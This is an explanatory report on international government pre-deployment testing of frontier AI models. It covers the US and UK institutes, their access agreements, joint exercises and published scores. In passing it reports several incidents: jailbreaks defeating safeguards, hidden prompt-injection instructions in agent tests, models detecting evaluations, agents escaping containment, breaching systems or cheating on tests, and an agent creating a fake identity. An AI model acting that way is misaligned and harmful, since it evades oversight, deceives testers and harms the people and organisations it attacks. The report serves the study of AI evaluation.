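# Major powers and shared testing of AI models before release

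## What shared testing before release means, and which arrangements exist

In shared testing, government institutes examine the most capable AI models before their public release and exchange methods or findings with their counterparts abroad. The practice dates from November 2023, when Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The two central institutes are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened that month as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. Both belong to a network of ten members, which does not include China. The cooperation is voluntary, and much of it depends on private companies because they build and hold the models.

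### Frontier models and the dangers testers look for

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, uses a similar definition. It covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, as well as narrower systems with harmful capabilities. The models that meet the definition change as the technology advances, so an institute that has tested one generation has to ask for access again when the next one arrives.

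Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its developer releases it to users. The governments at the Bletchley Park summit were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union described two severe risks more exactly in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The first is that a model could give meaningful help to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The second is that a model could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

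The American and British institutes tested for most of this in October 2024, when they had access for a limited period to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the US company Anthropic released it. They ran separate but complementary tests of biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and safeguards, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* from NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute. Some tests were plain question lists. In others the model worked as an agent, using software tools to work through a task step by step until it succeeded or ran out of steps. Scientists also watched the model at work, and specialists tried to write "jailbreaks", inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse.

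The model solved 32.5 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35 percent for the best of the older models that the Americans used for comparison. It solved 36 percent of the British institute's "apprentice" tasks, against 29 percent. Both institutes got past the safeguards they tested. The scores are now out of date, but the test design is still instructive. The testers measured how far the new model went beyond models already in public use, which is a narrower question than whether it was safe. NIST called the findings preliminary because time and resources were limited.

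Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the latest in a series of scientific reviews commissioned by the governments at Bletchley Park. According to AAP's summary, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each. This has made a clean result before release weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use.

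### Why one country's release is another country's risk

A company in California can put a model on the internet and have users, and victims, in every country the same day. This risk became real in 2026. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, described an incident in Australia in which an agent from the US company OpenAI accessed information on a government website without authorisation, as The Tribune reported in *Build machines that serve us*. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI start-up, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its model Claude had breached three companies' systems after a configuration error gave it internet access. Those breaches happened during testing, so models can be dangerous before release.

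At Bletchley Park, governments divided the work of testing by where a model is developed. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's record of the session, they recognised that each government has a growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate models developed in its own country. They planned to share the results with the countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Those countries would remain responsible for protecting their own citizens.

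This gives the developer's home state a head start, while every other state has to wait for what it chooses to pass on. Most states have no major AI developer. Even Britain has none, as The Indian Express noted in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan told reporters in October 2026 that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

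### Testing, practising and reporting

News coverage and official statements often treat three activities as one, though they require quite different things of a government or a company.

Testing an unreleased model is the most demanding form of shared testing. The developer has to give outsiders access while the model is still secret, and may change it in response to their findings before anyone uses it. In the Claude case, the institutes gave Anthropic their results before the public release.

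Institutes can also practise test methods together on a model that is already public. For their first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its trained parameters). They knew that some of their question sets were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones. This mattered little because the aim, as SG AISI explained in *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, was to learn how to run tests jointly rather than to produce new results. Such an exercise puts no company secrets at risk, but it doesn't show whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

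Reporting means telling another government about test results, an accident or an attack, and it requires no access to a model. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, or "super intelligence" incidents in the White House's preferred wording, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Asked about cooperation with China during the same summit, Trump said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. These positions are compatible, because a government can promise to report an accident without giving its rival access to its models.

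Close partners also withhold some findings from their reports. The published Claude results included only American biological findings, because the British institute was not publishing its own. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still listed what institutes should share as an open question. Canada's institute has since argued for as much transparency as possible about aims and methods, except for material such as weapons-related datasets and details of jailbreaks.

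### From Bletchley Park to San Diego

At the Bletchley Park summit on November 1 and 2, 2023, twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and resolved to cooperate. The session on testing, which produced a second text, was smaller and did not include China. It brought together Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Britain used the session to launch its institute, whose first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024.

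The same ten countries and the European Union met again at the Seoul summit on May 21, 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network of institutes. They said this might include sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents and building tests together. The ministers' statement on severe risks followed a day later, and it does not list China either.

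The network first met in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as chair. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the statement of intent at Seoul but have no seats of their own, although the European Commission has one. Kenya had not signed the statement, and joined after two US cabinet members made an announcement in September 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

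According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, the San Francisco agenda covered the testing of dangerous models, a common basis for risk assessments, and AI-generated images and text, for which governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million in research money.

Members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference, and confirmed a new name that dropped the word "safety": the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (from here on, the Network). Britain became Network Coordinator, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the new name as a shift in focus to the science of measurement. NIST was more combative in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and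 Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), writing that CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

The Network produces guidance on evaluation methods. In February 2026, for example, its members agreed that evaluators should set their objectives before they start and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The Network still had ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed a first best-practice document for outside evaluators, which UK AISI described in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This work does not give the Network a say in whether a company releases a model.

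### No treaty and no duty to hand over a model

None of these arrangements is a treaty or obliges a state to hand over a model, and the drafters were careful not to imply otherwise. At Bletchley Park, governments said that they "plan" to collaborate. After the Seoul meeting, the UK government told the press that the agreement had "committed" nations to launch a network, but the text that leaders signed states only a shared ambition to do so. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes a forum with four areas of work (research, testing, guidance and inclusion) and qualifies each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

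In Britain, AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The US executive order of June 2, 2026 likewise only invites developers to give the American government early access. So access can be lost and restored quickly. Kelly (2026) relayed reports in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Within weeks Washington had reversed its position, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

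On September 21, 2026, a group of 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, went further and called for mandatory pre-deployment testing. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. It is not binding either, and creates no mandatory testing regime, as the Hindustan Times observed in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

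*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a binding system modelled on the nuclear regime. An international agency would monitor national rules on frontier AI, and a supporting agreement would allow only states that complied to import the most advanced chips. Developing the network of institutes was an early phase of the plan, with compliance monitoring and trial inspections of data centres to come later. Governments have built the network but are still far from carrying out the later phases.

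### Five levels of participation

Signing requires so little of a state that a list of signatories is a poor guide to who takes part. A state's degree of participation is more useful to know, and five levels cover the range.

1. Endorsing statements. China did this at Bletchley Park in 2023, when it joined the declaration but not the smaller group on testing.
2. Joining and attending. Kenya entered the Network at this level in 2024, as a founding member that did not help to run the first joint exercise.
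3. Contributing to joint tests. Singapore did so in that exercise, where its specialists met weekly with the American and British teams to coordinate the work and analyse the results.
4. Allowing foreign pre-deployment testing. The United States has let the British institute examine American models before release, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026.
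5. Acting on a partner's findings. In OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company described how it had strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse after the British institute found weaknesses in them. NIST also credited work done in partnership with the British institute with security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The example at level 5 is a company's decision, not a government's. Level 4 requires a company's consent in addition to any government permission.

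A state can skip levels. Britain, the United States and France were not among the 22 signatories of September 2026, though all three belong to the Network and Britain's institute routinely tests unreleased models. A state may also be at a low level for reasons other than reluctance. Kenya, for example, cannot reach level 4 because it has no frontier developer whose models it could open to foreign testers. The United States and China do have such developers, so their levels are much better evidence of their policies.

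## How a government institute gets to test an unreleased model

An institute can't test an unreleased model until the developer gives it access. The most fully documented test is of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that the American and British institutes examined in October 2024. They published a summary and a long technical report. Most later tests have much less public documentation.

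### The agreements

Britain's AISI was first, announcing in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. It examined the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic launched it that June. The American institute signed its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It planned to work with the British on its feedback to both companies, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The two governments had agreed in April to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange experts. Each test still needed a company's consent, because companies owned the models.

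The Trump administration later renegotiated both American agreements. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements follow directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. They are meant to encourage voluntary product improvements and give the government a clear picture of "the state of international AI competition". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the five companies as all the major American frontier labs, though that leaves out Meta.

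By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements also cover testing after release, so the total doesn't show how many models the government tested beforehand.

AISI has similar arrangements. It works with OpenAI and Anthropic on a voluntary basis, signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day CAISI announced its own. MLex (2025) reported that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025.

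AISI is also much better funded than CAISI. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, so the better-funded institute depends on foreign companies for models to test.

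### Safeguards on or off

In the Claude test, the institutes' software sent text to the model through a programming interface and received text back. Deeper access would also let testers fine-tune the model, which means giving it extra training on a particular kind of task. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists fine-tuning among the methods for finding out what a model can do. Without it, testers may miss abilities that a determined user could bring out later.

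Whether the safeguards are on matters just as much. A tester who wants to know if a model can help to build a weapon needs them off, because otherwise the tester can't tell whether the model is refusing or unable to help. Testing the safeguards themselves requires them to be on, preferably in the form that users will encounter. Developers frequently provide models to CAISI with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST, and the agreements allow for testing in classified environments.

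Companies have also let the institutes test unfinished safeguards. US CAISI and UK AISI both tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic describes this testing in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* and says the findings helped it strengthen its defences.

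A drawback of early access is that the model may not be finished. When the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, it did not yet have all the protections planned for the public version. It also made errors when calling software tools and formatting its answers. The testers rewrote their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but a version that handled tools better might have scored higher.

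### The time allowed and the tests

Neither the full report on Claude by US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) nor the o1 report gives the number of days the institutes had access to the model. The Claude report mentions only "a limited period of access", and the o1 report uses almost the same phrase.

In October 2024, AISI was piloting three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff spend another one to two weeks testing manually, looking for better ways to draw out the model's abilities and devising new attacks on its safeguards. For a large jump in capability, AISI would add full expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and perhaps trials of whether people do dangerous tasks better with the model's help, which can take several weeks. AISI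 called this an ideal it was still working towards.

To test Claude, staff first ran early versions of the tests on a set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might have held the model back. They adjusted the prompts and the software around the model, then ran the full set of tests. Keeping the practice tasks separate matters because tuning prompts on the real test would overstate the model's ability.

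In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, in a loop:

1. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of every step so far.
2. The model writes out some reasoning and proposes an action, such as running a command.
3. The software carries out the command in a sealed-off virtual computer and adds the result to the record.

The loop then repeats. In the American hacking tests of o1, the model had ten attempts at each of the 40 challenges, with a limit of 100 messages per attempt.

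The main score, Pass@10, is the share of challenges that a model solved at least once in those ten attempts. A model with a one in ten chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten. Pass@10 suits hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. On this measure o1 solved 45 percent of the challenges, compared with an average success rate of 35 percent on single attempts, according to the full o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

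### What the two joint tests found

The Claude exercise was the first time the two institutes had shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks, which is partly justified because each institute ran its own tests, although they worked together to improve the methods and interpret the results. They repeated the arrangement for o1, which OpenAI released on December 5, 2024. The table gives the main scores, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

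| Test | Run by | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | United States | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | Britain | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
| Improving a machine-learning model | United States | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | Britain | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | Britain | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

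These tests are small, and many of the gaps are smaller than they look. Claude trailed by only one task out of 40 on the American hacking challenges. A score of 45 percent on 40 tasks has a standard error of about eight percentage points (√(0.45 × 0.55 / 39) ≈ 0.08), so o1's ten-point lead is not much more than one standard error. The lead is more convincing when the tasks are compared individually, because o1 solved everything that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had.

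In biology, the American institute used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, Claude did significantly worse than human experts on everything except reading tables from research papers. With bioinformatics software, it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The o1 model also improved with such tools. A test without the tools would have missed these improvements, and a real user would probably have the tools.

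The institutes tested safeguards only on Claude. The American institute used publicly known jailbreaks, which worked in most cases. The British institute also used some of its own and could routinely get past the safeguards.

Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI test o1's hacking abilities, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Overall, the two institutes found o1 roughly level with models already in use, except in cryptography.

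The institutes did not declare either model safe. The Claude report includes a disclaimer against reading the results as an indication of whether the system is "safe or appropriate for release".

### Who reads the findings

The developer is the first party outside the institute to see the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI both received initial findings before releasing their models. The public results for Claude appeared four weeks after the model's release, and those for o1 appeared 13 days after its release.

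In the United States, other government agencies are the next to read the institute's findings. In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS, which it chairs. The founding members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, including the National Security Agency and ten national laboratories. Their remit covers cyber and biological risks, nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Staff from across the government may join CAISI's evaluations and regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

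AISI's findings inform its dealings with a wider group that includes companies, national security partners and "international counterparts", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI says it can't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material, and the same concern presumably limits what it shares with foreign partners.

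Most people see only the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and testing. The card gives the developer's account of what the government found, and readers usually have no government report to check it against.

The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later refused to give key documents on the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

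### No published joint test since o1

AISI's publications up to late October 2026 include no further joint American and British test of an unreleased model. Both institutes have continued testing, and the work on Anthropic's classifiers shows that they still examined some of the same unreleased systems. But AISI published its 2026 hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its own.

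The closest thing to a successor is a joint test of a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which the two institutes carried out in July 2026. They published the results a week after the model's launch, when its trained parameters were not yet available to download. They found it well behind the leading American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Still, its safeguards did not prevent the attempts, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten.

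The institutes tested a current model, Kimi K3, together and put both their names to a single set of findings. But users already had the model, and the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how it was hosted. The exercise doesn't show that the US and UK still pool their results on American models before release.

The Kimi report was also an exception to a new halt in US publication of AI assessments. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They had already told it to take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued testing internally. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

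By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. One director had lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told AP. Critics feared that the office might alter or tone down CAISI's findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence. Very little published work is now available to allies that relied on it.

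### Where the process breaks down

An institute that finds something alarming can tell the company and its own government, but it can do little more. AISI is not a regulator, and the developer decides whether to release a model, as the trade association techUK (2024) pointed out soon after the institute began work. CAISI lacks permanent legal standing. An institute can also fail to get access to a model, as Britain's did in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until American agencies had reviewed them.

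Short test windows tend to understate what a model can do. Users have months to find better prompts and tools, so they will probably get more out of a model than the testers did, a point US AISI and UK AISI made about Claude. Limits on computing have a similar effect. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability, and warned that low-budget tests could understate the danger, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A low score from a quick test is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless. A high score is more informative if the model did not cheat, but testers can no longer assume that, because in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

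The tests themselves can also cause harm. AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test in 2026. It has since changed the security of its test systems and says work remains.

Partners abroad also can't repeat the work, so they have to take the findings largely on trust. Of the 47 British hacking challenges, 32 were private. Britain withheld its biology results for o1, as it had for Claude. The version that the institutes tested may differ from the one on sale, and a foreign institute that pays for ordinary access gets the model with its safeguards on.

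Even each institute's own scores differ from one exercise to the next. The upgraded Claude scored 57 percent on the American machine-learning tasks in November 2024. In December it was among the comparison models, yet the best score the Americans reported for any of them was 49 percent. British scores rose instead, with the best comparison model scoring 58 percent on general reasoning, although no model had scored above 47 percent a month before. Perhaps not every model took every test, or changes in the set-up shifted the scores. The o1 summary also contradicts the full report, listing the model's score on the apprentice-level hacking tasks as 36 percent instead of 46. A partner with access to the tasks and the model could resolve such discrepancies in an afternoon.

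### The case for voluntary access

Defenders of the present system argue that companies are more open with a partner than they would be with a regulator. AISI calls itself a "constructive partner" whose feedback helps developers improve their safeguards. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a September 2026 letter that "trusted relationships" let the institute test models that mark big jumps in capability, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. He also acknowledged in the letter that AISI had not had access to Anthropic's latest model.

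Decent evidence supports the claim about candour. Companies have given the institutes models without safeguards, as well as defences that were still in development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed weaknesses that the institutes found. The evidence can't show whether a legal duty would make companies less forthcoming. A law could require them to hand over a model without safeguards, but it would be much harder to require an engineer to explain where the weak points are.

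The other argument is speed. NIST says CAISI's agreements are flexible enough to adapt quickly to new developments, and White House advisers such as the investor David Sacks have warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation. A voluntary test can start as soon as the company sends the model, but the company also chooses the release date, and an earlier release leaves the testers less time.

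## The joint test exercises of the government institutes

The Network's joint exercises use models that companies have already released, so they build common methods without giving any member access to an unreleased model. Members have published three of these exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual one in February 2025 and one on AI agents in July 2025.

### The pilot: one model, three scores

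American, British and Singaporean staff tested Llama 3.1 405B on three public question sets. GSM8K consists of primary-school maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions whose answers aren't in the text, to see whether the model makes something up. MMMLU compares performance across fourteen languages.

On the maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples ahead of each problem and had it reason step by step before answering. The Americans and Singaporeans even used the same eight examples. Yet the Americans recorded 96.4 percent correct answers, the British 94.8 percent and the Singaporeans 89.9 percent.

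To find out why, the teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's replies together. According to SG AISI, they traced the differences to two routine parts of the set-up, the token limit and the parser. The token limit caps how much text the model may write (a token is a word or part of a word), so a model that reaches it in the middle of its reasoning never gets to the answer. The parser is the software that picks the final answer out of the reply. If it picks the wrong number, a correct solution counts as a mistake. After the teams aligned their settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent and its error rate fell from 10.1 to 3.8 percent, so about six in ten of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the test set-up.

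The reading scores differed because the institutes prompted the model differently. The Americans had it reason before answering, gave it prescriptive instructions and spent extra time improving them. They got an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 82.7. The British used basic instructions and got 73.3. Singapore added four examples to basic instructions and got 77.5. If a government had set a danger threshold of 80, the Americans would have reported that the model was above it, while the British and Singapore would have reported that it was below.

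Which of these three scores is most useful depends on what an institute wants to know. It should work hard on its prompts if it wants to know what a determined user could get out of a model, but probably not if it wants to know about ordinary use. The teams found that reporting the spread of scores across different strategies was more informative than reporting any one score.

Only the Americans ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were in English whatever the language of the question, which may have widened the gap. For future exercises, the members discussed registering the experimental plan in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

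### Ten languages and an unreliable grader

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the multilingual exercise, which tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Member institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages and had a third AI model grade the responses. Institute staff then graded the responses in languages they knew, and their grades overrode the model's.

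Human graders found 85.1 percent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's, according to the full report by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, although every language scored within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. They were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one of the models handled only about half of these acceptably. The testers were surprised that English did worse than the other languages on privacy.

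The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 percent of the Japanese responses and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. An institute without Japanese speakers would therefore have misjudged nearly one response in five. The AI grader's most common mistake was accepting responses that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, the user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would require and recommended consulting a lawyer. The AI grader passed the response because of the warning, but the human grader failed it because the detail seemed to endorse and enable the act.

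Accurate translation didn't solve every problem. Canadian staff graded the Cantonese responses with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. A prompt about violating the copyright of *The Waste Land* was useless because T.S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Most languages also had few graders, and the results come from a single run.

A separate part of the exercise dealt with hacking. Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and on about 13,000 prompts from a French test, with ten attempts at each. This time the members agreed on prompts before they started and used the same software, Britain's Inspect. This saved them from reconciling results afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The members published no hacking scores.

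### Agents that use tools

The agent exercise was the largest of the three. Singapore led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two models had to carry out 156 tasks in each of nine languages using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send private data to a stranger. A third type was harmless but vague enough that a careless agent might email the wrong person.

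Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the larger model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. These rates are well below those in the multilingual exercise, but they measure competence as well as safety. An agent failed the vague tasks if it couldn't operate its tools, and it also failed if it refused a harmless request. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures. Small gaps between languages mean little, because a pass rate of 40 percent on 156 tasks has a standard error of about four percentage points.

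Learning from the multilingual exercise, the institutes used two AI graders instead of one and hid the AI verdicts from the human graders, who might otherwise have followed them. The two AI graders still disagreed with the humans on about 23 and 28 percent of cases on average. Some agents also noticed they were in a simulation, which was a newer problem. One created a fake identity, used it to apply for a US Social Security number and added a reminder to use such simulations responsibly.

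Britain led the hacking tests. Its institute, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks, and changed one setting at a time. The most instructive setting was temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Model E did worse at temperatures above 0.85, while Model F's performance hardly changed. The testers suspected that other settings were protecting Model F, which, unlike Model E, could choose only among the 64 most likely tokens at each step. So two institutes that use the same temperature may still be testing under different conditions. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the work, mistakenly swaps the two models.

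Chance also had a large effect on the scores. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt at each task could have given quite a different score. Five attempts per task were enough to eliminate most of the uncertainty that repeated testing could address.

Removing a single tool, rewording the instructions or raising the token limit made no significant difference. Model E used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes. The British institute cautioned that this might not hold for more capable models, and its 2026 tests showed that it did not, so settings that the institutes agree on in one year may be wrong for the next year's models.

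### Who took part, and where the Americans were

| Member | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Ran tests | Co-led; ran all ten languages | Led fraud and leak tests |
| Britain | Ran tests | Co-led; ran hacking tests | Led and ran hacking tests |
| United States | Ran tests | Helped analyse hacking tests | Not listed |
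| Japan | Gave input | Co-led; ran Japanese tests | Translated and graded |
| Australia | Gave input | Ran Mandarin tests | Ran hacking tests |
| European Union | Gave input | Helped analyse hacking tests | Ran hacking tests |
| France | Gave input | Supplied a hacking test | Supplied tasks; ran variations |
| South Korea | Gave input | Translated hacking tests | Ran variations |
| Canada | Gave input | Translated and graded | Translated and graded |
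| Kenya | Gave input | Graded responses | Wrote ten fraud tasks; graded |

For the pilot, the published account mentions only "input from other Network Members", without naming them.

The full reports on the multilingual and agent exercises list nine participating members, not including the United States. For the multilingual exercise, this is probably because the full report covers only the language tests. The original account from February 2025 credits the Americans with input and analysis on the hacking tests, as does the version that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes prepared for the Paris summit that month.

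It matters more that the United States was absent from the agent exercise. Japan's institute says ten countries took part in the exercises, but every detailed account of the agent tests lists nine members. Even so, the hacking tests used CAISI's version of Cybench, and an American representative joined the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver where the Network published the results, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

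The published accounts include no reason for the absence. Only a month earlier, the commerce secretary had announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The reorganisation may have left the Americans short of time or changed their priorities, but this is a guess.

A member could be on the list without being able to do the tests alone. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined every member's role and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from grading responses to designing tasks, and its staff are co-authors of the report on agents, but there is no record of Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues argue that a country in this position contributes to evaluations without controlling them.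 Kenya would need no company's permission to repeat the tests on open-weight models, but it would still need the computing power and the staff.

### The new name and the San Diego principles

The Network changed its name in December 2025. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) cited a draft document that described the change as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. In the UK government's announcement, the word "safety" appears only in the old name.

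As coordinator, Britain took on helping partners develop practical tests and, in 2026, turning their shared lessons into detailed guidance. It could start from the eight areas of agreement from the San Diego meeting, which UK AISI published in February. Several match lessons from the exercises. Evaluators should read transcripts to check for faults, report how uncertain their results are, and consider different languages and cultures. They should also decide whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, the choice that had made the reading scores differ in the pilot.

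Members didn't agree on how flexible report templates should be. They also left open whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm.

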